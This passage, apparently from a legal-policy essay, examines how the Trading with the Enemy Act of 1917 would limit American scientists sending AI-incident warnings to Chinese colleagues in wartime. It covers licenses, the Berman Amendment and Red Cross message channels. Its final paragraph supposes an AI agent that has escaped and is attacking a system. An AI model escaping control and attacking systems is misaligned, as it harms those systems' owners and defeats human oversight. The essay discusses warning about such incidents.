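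Fighting alone does not trigger the last stage. Under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, a war begins when Congress declares it, which it last did in 1942. The United States fought in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq without a declaration. If American and Chinese forces clashed over Taiwan, the emergency rules might remain the only ones in force, in which case the draft AI safety exemption would still apply.

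A declaration of war would immediately change the scientists' legal position. Section 3 of the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 forbids trading with an enemy without the President's license. It also forbids sending an enemy a letter, book, plan, telegram or any other communication out of the United States without a license, whether directly or through someone else. The Act defines an enemy mainly as a person who lives in enemy territory, regardless of nationality. In a war with China, an American living in Shanghai would count as an enemy, but a Chinese scientist living in Boston would not unless the President extended the definition by proclamation.

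The Berman Amendment would not help, because it limits the emergency powers in section 5(b), a different part of the Act. Even the published paper would need a license if the American sent it to her colleague. She could probably still post it on an open website, since she would be addressing the public, but the government could argue that she meant it for him. She would have a First Amendment defence, but it would depend on judges being willing to restrain a President in wartime.

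The draft does not change section 3, and Congress would be very unlikely to lift it for scientists during a war. But the section lets the President grant licenses and prescribe exemptions, so officials could prepare a license in peacetime that covered only warnings of AI incidents. The license might let an American researcher give a warning to a US agency, which would pass it to a neutral government or the Red Cross for delivery to China.

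During the Second World War, the Red Cross carried civilians' family messages between enemy countries. Censors read the messages, which were usually limited to 25 words. A warning that an AI agent had escaped, with the name of the system it was attacking, would fit within that limit. Instructions for repairing the safeguard would need a longer message, and officials would have to decide whether to send them to an enemy.
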